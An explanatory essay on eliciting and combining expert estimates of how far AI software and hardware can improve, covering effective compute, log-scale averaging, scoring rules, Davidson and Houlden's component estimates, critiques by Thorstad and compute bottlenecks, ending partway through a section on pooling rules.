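# Eliciting and reconciling expert estimates of AI capability ceilings that differ by many orders of magnitude

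## What a capability ceiling is, and why estimates of it lie so far apart

A capability ceiling is the level at which AI stops improving because it has reached a physical or practical limit. Nobody has observed one, so researchers estimate it from indirect evidence, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. The estimates vary enormously, and even one team's estimate can span a wide range. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a rough estimate that AI software could still improve by 9 to 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the top of the range is 100 million times the bottom. People who need a usable figure have to combine such estimates or find out why they differ. Statisticians and forecasting researchers have worked on both tasks, mostly for other questions.

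The height of the ceiling matters because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Progress could become self-reinforcing, with each better system speeding up research on the next, and the ceiling limits how far that could go. It also affects how fast progress can get, because a higher ceiling gives progress more time to accelerate, as Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* points out.

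*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes this effect in a simple model. The returns to research are given by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows once it falls below 1. In the model, r drops by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's median starting value is 1.2, so r falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, a range they call a "massive remaining uncertainty". If it is 6 orders away, acceleration ends after a tenfold improvement in software efficiency, and if it is 16, after an improvement of about 460 times. They also note that two sceptics, Erdil and Barnett, doubt that a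 software-driven explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. That claim is about when acceleration ends, which could happen well below the ceiling.

We can learn little from past progress about where the ceiling is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives the standard equation for growth that levels off, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the capability of AI, k its early growth rate and K the ceiling. While A is a millionth of K, the second term reduces growth by one part in a million. No measurement of AI progress is nearly that exact, so the same record of growth would fit a ceiling a million times today's level or a trillion times today's level.

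### Effective compute

Estimates of the ceiling are usually in units of effective compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Effective compute is this number multiplied by the efficiency of the software, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a new method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach a level of skill that took the old method 10²⁶, the efficiency gain is 100-fold, and the smaller training run counts as 10²⁶ operations of effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used this idea to compare 2018 models with 2012 models, based on how far developers would have had to scale up the older methods to match the newer results.

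Effective compute has weaknesses as a unit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that it is relative to whichever measure of performance the researcher picks. The efficiency gain can also change with the size of the training run. Epoch AI reports one comparison in which the gain from an older design to the now-standard Transformer was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Effective compute also differs from capability. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current designs good at tasks where nobody has a clean way to grade the answers. A system could have a very distant ceiling in effective compute and still stop improving at such tasks quite soon.

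### Measuring and averaging across many orders of magnitude

The base-10 logarithm of a number counts its orders of magnitude, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 10⁹, 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ are evenly spaced. When numbers are multiplied, their logarithms add. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that in ten years better algorithms raised the efficiency of training by more than 4 orders of magnitude, while raw computing power grew by 7. The combined gain is more than 11 orders of magnitude, or more than 100 billion-fold.

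The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating of players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

The scale matters even more for averages. Suppose five experts place the ceiling 1, 6, 12, 13 and 16 orders of magnitude above today's level. The median, or middle answer, is 12. The arithmetic mean adds the five factors (10, a million and so on) and divides by five, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁵, or 15.3 orders of magnitude. Almost all of that comes from the highest answer. The geometric mean multiplies the factors and takes the fifth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms, and gives 9.6 orders of magnitude. If the highest answer were 14 instead of 16, the arithmetic mean would fall by a factor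 of 90 and the geometric mean by a factor of 2.5, while the median would not change.

The same thing happens with real data. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. In one version of the analysis, the logarithms have a mean of 1.64, which corresponds to a 44-fold gain a year, and a median of 1.21, which corresponds to a 16-fold gain.

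An expert can also give a whole distribution instead of a single number. A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies, and the median is the 50th percentile. Davidson and Houlden treat every distance between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude as equally likely, so their 10th percentile is 7, their median is 11 and their 90th percentile is 15.

Probabilities need different treatment because they cannot go above 100 percent. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50 percent means odds of 1, and 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds, which are the base-10 logarithm of the odds, are 0 at 50 percent, about −2 at 1 percent and about −4 at 0.01 percent. Two experts who answer 1 percent and 0.01 percent are less than one percentage point apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about 100. The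 arithmetic mean of their probabilities is roughly 0.5 percent, while the midpoint of their log-odds corresponds to 0.1 percent.

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. (Some authors add the squares for both outcomes, which gives a scale from 0 to 2.) The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better in both. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) classes both as strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. The forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

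The Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 1 percent and another gives it one in a million. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, while their logarithmic scores (with natural logarithms) are 4.6 and 13.8. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains the difference by how steeply the expected penalty rises as a forecast moves away from the true probability. For the Brier score, it rises equally steeply whatever the true probability is. For the logarithmic score, a small error of a given size adds about 25 times as much to the expected penalty when the true probability is 1 percent as when it is 50 percent. If the event does not happen, as is usual with rare events, both rules give the two forecasters nearly the same score.

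### Ceilings, small probabilities and dates

AI experts disagree by large factors about three kinds of quantity. The first is a physical or technical magnitude, such as a capability ceiling, which has a true value even if no one ever learns it. The second is a small probability, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by some year. The third is a date, such as the arrival of human-level AI, which depends heavily on growth rates.

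The spread is extreme for small probabilities too. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) analysed 163 forecasts of extinction from AI made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, converted to annual risk. Grilo left out the seven forecasts of exactly zero because zero has no logarithm. Among the rest, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th, and the arithmetic mean was 0.12 percent a year, about 22 times the geometric mean.

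Epoch AI collected estimates of how much the efficiency of AI software improves each year. Including error margins, the estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large differences in the total. Over six years, threefold yearly improvement multiplies efficiency by 729, and tenfold yearly improvement multiplies it by a million.

Most research on eliciting expert estimates concerns probabilities and dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, reviews forecasting methods that mostly predict when a capability will first appear. Even specialists in self-improving AI give the ceiling modest attention. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the smallest group of papers, with 60, covers the conditions, limits and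 safety of self-improvement.

Lessons from those other questions apply to the ceiling only under certain conditions. Averaging helps when some experts err high and others low. If they all start from the same figure for the human brain, a mistake in that figure moves every answer in the same direction, and averaging won't remove it. One extreme answer among five can shift a mean probability by at most 20 percentage points, but it can shift a mean ceiling by any amount, because estimates of the ceiling have no upper bound.

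Feedback is probably the hardest part to transfer. Election forecasters find out within months whether they were right, so researchers can learn whose judgement to trust. An estimate of the ceiling can't be checked this way unless AI stops improving, and even then the cause might be a temporary obstacle. Progress can refute a low estimate, since a ceiling of ten times today's level is wrong once software is twenty times better, but it can't confirm a high one. Forecasts of dates are similarly hard to score when the event hasn't happened by the scoring date, and *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) covers how to grade them fairly.

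### Where the spread comes from

Experts may give different numbers because they define the quantity differently, hold different evidence, reason with different models or answer differently worded questions.

Different definitions of the ceiling can by themselves make estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Ord lists six places where improvement might stop: the limits of intelligence itself, of intelligence per unit of resources, of the type of hardware, of the type of algorithm, of the available training data, and some earlier obstacle built into the AI that starts the process. The best possible silicon chip, for instance, may perform far below what physics allows. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude within current technology and about 6 if engineers approach a basic physical limit on energy use. These estimates come from the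 same team and evidence, but differ about 10,000-fold because they refer to different limits. Both also exclude human constraints such as regulation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that power, cooling and data-centre construction may hold AI back well before any limit on computation does, so a practical ceiling could be lower still.

Even "room for better software" can mean either more capability from the same training compute or the same capability from less compute. Davidson and Houlden use the first meaning and think there could be much less room under the second, because no software will make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert.

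Evidence on the key quantities is poor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models are very roughly 100,000 times less efficient than humans at learning, measured against the computation a brain has used by adulthood. But the brain's computation is uncertain. A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy judged 10¹⁵ FLOP per second more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave a chance of under 10 percent that the task needs more than 10²¹. Those figures differ by a factor of a million, and the higher one would eliminate the 100,000-fold gap. Estimates of how far hardware can improve also depend on an uncertain quantity, the brain's energy efficiency. According to the essay *Brain Efficiency*, chips that match the brain should have about 6 orders of magnitude of improvement left if the brain falls that far short of the practical limits,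 but very little if it is already close to them.

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Part of the reason is that people need a model to turn data into an estimate. According to Epoch AI, one analysis of software progress relied on the assumption that all AI companies have equally good software at any given time, and a critic showed that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

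Models also differ on whether more computation keeps increasing capability. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that small errors accumulate so quickly in long-range predictions that extra computing power soon stops helping, which would limit useful intelligence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but replies that humans need not be anywhere near them. Depending on how far away those limits are, an extra order of magnitude of effective compute may help a great deal or hardly at all, and counting orders of magnitude can't settle which.

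Wording can change an expert's answer even when the expert's beliefs stay the same. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, although the two sound much alike. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing a question can shift dates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The effect can be far larger with small probabilities. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public about extinction in terms of odds, with examples of rare events, the median answer was about six orders of magnitude lower than when they asked for a percentage. One of the organisers' employees, in a discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought that experts were probably less susceptible, since most had settled views beforehand, but added that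 forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied". Experts can be asked about the ceiling as a factor, a number of orders of magnitude or a number of years of progress at the recent pace, and an expert who has never thought in one of these units may well give an answer in it that contradicts their answers in the other two.

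## Estimates of the ceiling built from components

People who estimate the ceiling usually split the distance to it into parts, guess the size of each part, and multiply the guesses, or add them if they are in orders of magnitude. Two such estimates include enough of the working to check. Davidson and colleagues cover software, chips and energy, while Davidson and Houlden cover only software but divide it more finely.

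### Software, chips and energy

For software, Davidson and colleagues assume that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would take 10²⁹ operations to train. If an operation in GPT-6 is worth as much as one in the brain, GPT-6 would learn 5 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by at least that much. They add another 4 to 12 orders for ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in humans, which gives a total of 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13.

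Their estimate for chips has a firmer basis because it rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one has to erase at least 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, so a joule allows at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Current chip technology might deliver only the first 2 of these. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

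A mistake about the number of erasures would have little effect on the estimate. If each operation needed 100 erasures instead of 10, the estimate would fall by one order of magnitude. At 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, almost 6 orders of magnitude below the limit.

Energy ultimately limits chip production. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They suppose that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy available to the economy by about 3,000, for a combined factor of 300,000. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add a further factor of a billion, or 9 orders of magnitude.

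Chip technology is measured in operations per joule and chip production in joules, so the two can be multiplied without double counting. Software and chip technology together come to 19 orders of magnitude. Chip production on Earth raises the total to 24, and the full output of the sun raises it to 33. These totals round the 6.5 orders for chip technology down to 6 and the 5.5 orders for production on Earth down to 5. Without the rounding, the last total would be 34. That tenfold difference is small next to the 8 orders of magnitude between the top and bottom of the range for software.

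Such numbers are hard to picture as capabilities. Forethought counts every 3 orders of magnitude as one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software would be worth about four more jumps, chip technology two, and chip production between two and five. The four software jumps are the same estimate as a ten-trillion-fold improvement, though they sound much more modest. The conversion only works if capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has in recent years.

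### Seven ways to learn better than a human

Davidson and Houlden start instead from the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They define it as AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ operations. A human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ (10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, which is about 10⁹ seconds), so the AI learns 4 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a human. Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for this gap.

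They then list seven ways learning could be more efficient than in humans. A factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Escape from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
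| Going further in the directions in which people already vary | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Sum | | 4 to 14 |

The gain from more training data has the widest range and the most explicit calculation. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that for a given amount of computation, language models learn best with roughly 20 pieces of text (tokens) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, which play a role similar to parameters. If it takes in one data point per second, it gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years, around two million times fewer than the rule recommends. A model that followed the rule could match the brain's performance with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. The range goes down to a factor of 10 because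 the brain may not follow the same rule as language models, and because one data point per second is an arbitrary way to count what a person sees and hears.

Some of the other gains also come with a rough calculation. A person can study with focus for at most about 8 hours a day and an AI for 24, which gives the factor of 3 for relevant data. For human variation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would correspond to 10 times as much computation.

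The remaining ranges are closer to guesses. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts only in response to its neighbours, whereas AI training can adjust a whole network at once. But AI hardware has its own constraints, such as limited access to memory. Evolution is a blind search that misses good solutions, so better learning algorithms probably exist, but nobody knows how much better they are. AI systems could also exchange their internal states directly instead of talking. Davidson and Houlden estimate a gain of 3 to 10 times from this, but give no calculation.

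They judged the top of the summed range "extremely high" and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they lowered the top from 14 orders of magnitude to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders between the automated researcher and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. In a variant of the model that starts with the AI of 2025, they use 9 to 19 orders.

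### Adding up the uncertainty

The range of 4 to 14 comes from adding all the low ends and then all the high ends, so it is a poor guide to the likely total. To reach 14, all seven gains would have to be at the top of their ranges at once, which is extremely unlikely if they are independent.

If each gain is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the mean of the total is the sum of the midpoints, 3 + 0.75 + 1.5 + 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 9 orders of magnitude. The variance of a uniform distribution is its squared width divided by 12, and variances of independent quantities add. The squared widths are 16, 0.25, 4, 2.25, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which sum to 24, so the total has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The middle 90 percent of the distribution runs from about 6.7 to 11.3 orders, which is less than half as wide as the full range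 from 4 to 14.

Two-thirds of that variance comes from the gain from more training data. If we knew that this gain was 4.5 orders of magnitude, as the calculation for language models suggests, the mean would rise to 10.5 and the 90 percent range would shrink to about 9.2 to 11.8. Settling this question would therefore narrow the estimate more than settling the other six combined.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show how multiplying best guesses can mislead in the opposite direction. The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of factors. In their simplified example, nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2, and their product is the chance that a given star has intelligent life. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion, or 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. But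 if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about one time in five. Multiplying best guesses hides this possibility, while adding up the extremes of the seven gains exaggerates how likely the extremes are. Combining whole distributions avoids both mistakes.

The seven gains probably aren't independent. Tom Davidson later explained that he had interviewed people about how learning could improve on the brain and how large each gain might be, and then asked others to review the numbers. If these people tend to underestimate technologies that nobody has built, they will have underestimated most of the gains.

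Shared errors of this kind restore much of the lost width. If every pair of gains has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 1.4 to 2.3 and the 90 percent range becomes roughly 5.3 to 12.7. If all seven always fall at the same point in their ranges, the sum is spread evenly from 4 to 14 and the 90 percent range is 4.5 to 13.5. The mean is 9 in every case. The same seven guesses therefore give a range less than 5 orders of magnitude wide if their errors are independent and 9 orders wide if the errors move together, and nobody has tested either assumption.

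Davidson and Houlden avoid the question by treating every total from 6 to 16 as equally likely. This gives more weight to the extremes than assuming independent gains would, and is probably the safer choice. Cutting the top from 14 to 10 is harder to justify. Overlap between gains is a good reason to lower the high end, but it should lower the low end too. Nobody has come near the limit, so the fact that a number seems very high is a weak reason to reduce it.

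### Is the range too narrow?

Readers of the paper made a similar complaint in an online discussion. One asked why fundamentally better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the number. The reader also worried that the simulation and the economic equations would make the forecast look better supported than it was.

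Davidson agreed about the range. He said this item covered "all other possible improvements" and called it "especially ungrounded". He accepted that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulation assumed, and that he had probably underestimated it. The paper now warns that the estimate involves guesswork and that some gains might exceed its upper figures.

If better algorithms could bring a gain of anywhere from 3 to 3 million times, the mean of the seven-part sum rises from 9 to 11.5 orders of magnitude, so changing this one guess raises the middle of the estimate by a factor of about 300. The 90 percent range becomes roughly 8 to 15 orders of magnitude, even if all the gains are independent.

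Davidson disputed the claim that the paper had no evidence about the limit, because readers can check the calculations behind some of the gains, and the interviews found several large improvements on the brain when they might have found none. This is fair, but the existence of several large gains supports the lower end of the range and is much weaker evidence for where the upper end should be.

Another reader found that the paper had originally given the sum of the high ends as 12 instead of 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept 10 as the upper figure in the main results. When he tried 16 instead, the chance that AI makes more than 3 years' worth of progress within one year hardly changed, but the chance of more than 10 years' worth rose by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 15 percent. The height of the ceiling therefore matters much more for forecasts of a very long acceleration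 than for forecasts of a brief one.

### What Anthropic's training figures change

New evidence can also move the starting point. In December 2026, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reported how well successive Anthropic models predict text. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training and that many of the models used considerably less.

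Davidson and Houlden assumed 10²⁸ operations for an automated researcher. Replacing that figure with 10²⁶ reduces the gap to human learning from 4 orders of magnitude to 2. If the uncertainty remains 2 orders on either side, this gap ranges from 0 to 4 orders, and the total distance to the ceiling ranges from 4 to 14 instead of 6 to 16. In their model, with median returns to research, progress accelerates for the first sixth of the distance. The midpoint of that distance falls from 11 orders to 9, so software would improve about 32-fold, instead of 68-fold, before progress began to slow.

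The ceiling stays the same in this calculation, but developers would already have covered 2 of the orders of magnitude by finding more efficient methods, so fewer would remain. A low figure for training compute can therefore mean that progress has been fast so far and that there is less still to come.

However, the Claude models may not be the automated researchers that the paper describes, which would have to replace every researcher at a company and might take far more computation to train than the models of 2026. Kaplan's statement also covers only most of the Claude models, and a reply to backslashN points out that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors.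 If the first automated researcher takes 10²⁷ operations, the gap is 3 orders of magnitude.

The estimate of the brain's computing speed also matters more when the gap is smaller. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second instead of 10¹⁵, a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁶ operations. An AI with the same training compute would then learn as efficiently as a person, and the case for further improvement would depend entirely on the seven gains beyond human learning.

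### The case for a nearer limit

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI can improve by many orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that several common features of research and technology count against it.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish get caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because enormous increases in labour and capital made up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity. AI systems doing research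 would face the same difficulty because the problems themselves get harder. Even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

Forethought cites hardware data showing that each doubling of research inputs yielded about 5 doublings of computation per dollar. This is compatible with the 18-fold growth in research effort needed from 1971 to 2014. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, and 18-fold growth is about 4 doublings, so each doubling of effort yielded about 5 doublings of output. Sustaining this progress required more and more human researchers. If AI does the research, better chips or software can supply the extra effort, so progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find.

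The margin is much thinner for software. Davidson and Houlden begin with an estimate of 1.4 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort in computer vision. They raise it to about 4 because better training also makes models more capable and because developers keep improving models after the main training run. They then lower it to 1.2, partly because they expect returns to worsen as software nears its limits. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and progress slows from the start if the value is below 1. Thorstad's argument is strongest here, because several of these adjustments are judgement calls and fairly small changes to them would reverse the result. Such changes would not move the ceiling, but AI might approach it so slowly that its height would hardly matter.

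Thorstad also questions how much room for improvement is left. After decades of work, search algorithms and neural networks may already be close to the best possible performance. The human brain is the main evidence against this, if the usual estimate of its computation is right. On hardware, Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. This fits the estimate that current chip technology can provide only 2 more orders of magnitude, while the remaining 4 depend on inventions that nobody has made.

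Thorstad's last argument is about how much capability an order of magnitude adds. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. The chess and Go results depend partly on the logarithmic Elo scale, but the broader point is sound, and the Forethought researchers largely accept it. When they equate 13 orders of magnitude with four jumps between GPT models, they assume that capability rises by an equal step each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. They disagree with Thorstad about how much four more jumps would matter.

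### Bottlenecks in computing power

Even a perfect researcher needs computers to run experiments. Thorstad gives a simple version of the problem: if nine-tenths of a process can be made much faster and the rest can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A more general version treats labour and computing power as inputs that can only partly replace each other. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the amount of compute for experiments, each as a multiple of today's level. One formula of a kind that economists often use is

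speed of progress = (0.5 × L^−0.2 + 0.5 × C^−0.2)^−5.

The speed of software progress is 1 when both inputs are at today's level. If compute stays at that level while AI labour grows without limit, the term with L shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 0.5^−5, or 32 times today's. If the two inputs were even harder to substitute for each other, with exponents of −0.5 and −2, the maximum would be 4 times today's speed.

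Davidson and Houlden assume that labour can replace compute more easily than the bottleneck formula allows. In their formula, leaving aside a deduction for researchers who duplicate each other's work, speed grows with the square root of labour and has no maximum. Their automated researchers provide a 900-fold increase in labour, which gives a 30-fold speed-up under their formula and about 10-fold under the bottleneck formula. A million-fold increase gives 1,000-fold and 24-fold. The gap between the two estimates therefore grows from a factor of about 3 when AI first takes over research to about 40 later on.

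A limit on the speed of AI progress can also limit how far AI gets. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply that, if research effort stays constant, software growth slows by a factor of about 1.78 with every tenfold improvement, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. After 6 orders of magnitude, the slowdown is 1.78⁶, or about 32, which cancels the whole speed-up from unlimited labour and returns progress to its original pace. After 10 orders of magnitude, progress would run at a tenth of that pace. A ceiling 16 orders of magnitude away would be practically out of reach without more computers.

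In reply to the bottleneck argument, Davidson and Houlden argue that software has improved quickly even though AI companies can't run many more of the most important experiments than before. These experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, and leading models have grown along with companies' compute. Davidson and Houlden also cite a survey in which AI researchers expected to work only 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. But researchers have no experience of labour outgrowing compute a million-fold, which is where the two formulas disagree most. Both calculations also hold compute fixed, while in reality it would keep growing.

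A related objection is that past software progress may have depended on growing compute. Suppose developers discover a method that helps mostly in large training runs, then use it to train much larger models. They will measure a big efficiency gain, but most of it would not have appeared with constant compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for rapid self-improvement but expects the effect to be small.

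Companies probably measure progress by comparing successive models, which also differ in compute. In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and a better one a year later with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company tests the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, and the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models. It would be much larger if companies compared methods across a thousandfold increase in compute. Davidson doesn't know how companies make the comparison and asks them to publish the data, which would help decide between the two sides by showing how much software improves when compute stays the same.

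### Limits upwards and downwards

Estimates of the ceiling differ partly because room for better software can mean either more capability from the same training compute or the same capability from less compute. Davidson and Houlden call the first direction "upwards" and the second "downwards". They estimate that the upwards limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, and they expect the downwards limit to be much nearer.

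Someone who thinks of efficiency as doing the same thing with less compute could therefore put the limit at a few orders of magnitude and still agree with Davidson and Houlden about everything else. The distinction also affects what we can infer from past progress. As a reason to doubt their own range, they mention that Epoch AI found that training efficiency for GPT-2-level models improved by 2 orders of magnitude over three years, and found no examples of much larger gains over any period. A reader commented online that this is progress downwards, where we should expect less room. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument against a high limit, and said he knew of no data on progress upwards. The reader added that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, but admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked.

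The same distinction is a problem for the estimate itself. The 4 orders of magnitude between the automated researcher and human learning measure room downwards, because they compare how much computation each needs to reach similar ability. The calculation behind the largest of the seven gains also measures room downwards, because it estimates how little computation a model could use to match the brain's performance. Counting these as room upwards assumes that a method that needs 10,000 times less computation to match a human would, with the full amount, perform like today's methods with 10,000 times more. That may be roughly true, but it would fail for methods whose benefits change with the size of the training run, and Davidson and Houlden give no separate evidence for it.

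## Rules for combining estimates, and what they do to extreme disagreement

Combining several estimates of the ceiling into a single answer requires choosing a rule. The choice hardly matters when experts roughly agree. If they all give an event a probability between 10 and 90 percent, the arithmetic mean of their probabilities and the geometric mean of their odds usually lie within 3 percentage points of each other. But when experts differ by many orders of magnitude, changing the rule can move the result more than changing the experts.

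### Four rules

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. If expert i gives an event the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to one, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple argument for this rule. Suppose one expert has a roughly correct model, the others add nothing useful, and we can't tell which expert that is. If wᵢ is the chance that it is expert i, the formula follows from the laws of probability. The formula also works for whole distributions, so the pooled chance that the ceiling lies in a given range is the weighted average of the experts' chances for that range.

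The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean. For each possible outcome j,

p(j) = c × p₁(j)^w₁ × p₂(j)^w₂ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ,

where the constant c makes the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the experts' log-odds. As Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, log-odds measure the strength of evidence. A finding that is ten times as likely if the event is going to happen multiplies the odds by ten, so it adds 1 to the base-10 log-odds. If experts start from the same probability and then see different evidence, the logarithmic pool gives the view of someone whose evidence has the average strength of theirs.

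The median is the oldest way to keep extreme answers from dominating. In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox, and the middle one was within nine pounds of the truth. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues report in *Forecast combinations* (2022) that researchers still disagree about whether the median or the mean is more accurate. A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme answers and averages the rest, is a compromise. The five experts in the earlier example placed the ceiling 1, 6, 12, 13 and 16 orders of magnitude away. Dropping the highest and lowest answers gives a trimmed mean of 10.3 orders, between the geometric mean of 9.6 and the median of 12.

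The median works badly when experts form two camps of similar size. Suppose five experts put the ceiling at 10³ times today's level and four put it at 10¹⁵. The median is 10³, but if one of the five switches to 10¹⁵, the median jumps by 12 orders of magnitude, while the geometric mean moves by only 1.3.

Quantile averaging combines distributions percentile by percentile. If Qᵢ(u) is the value below which expert i puts a share u of the probability, the pooled value is

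Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u).

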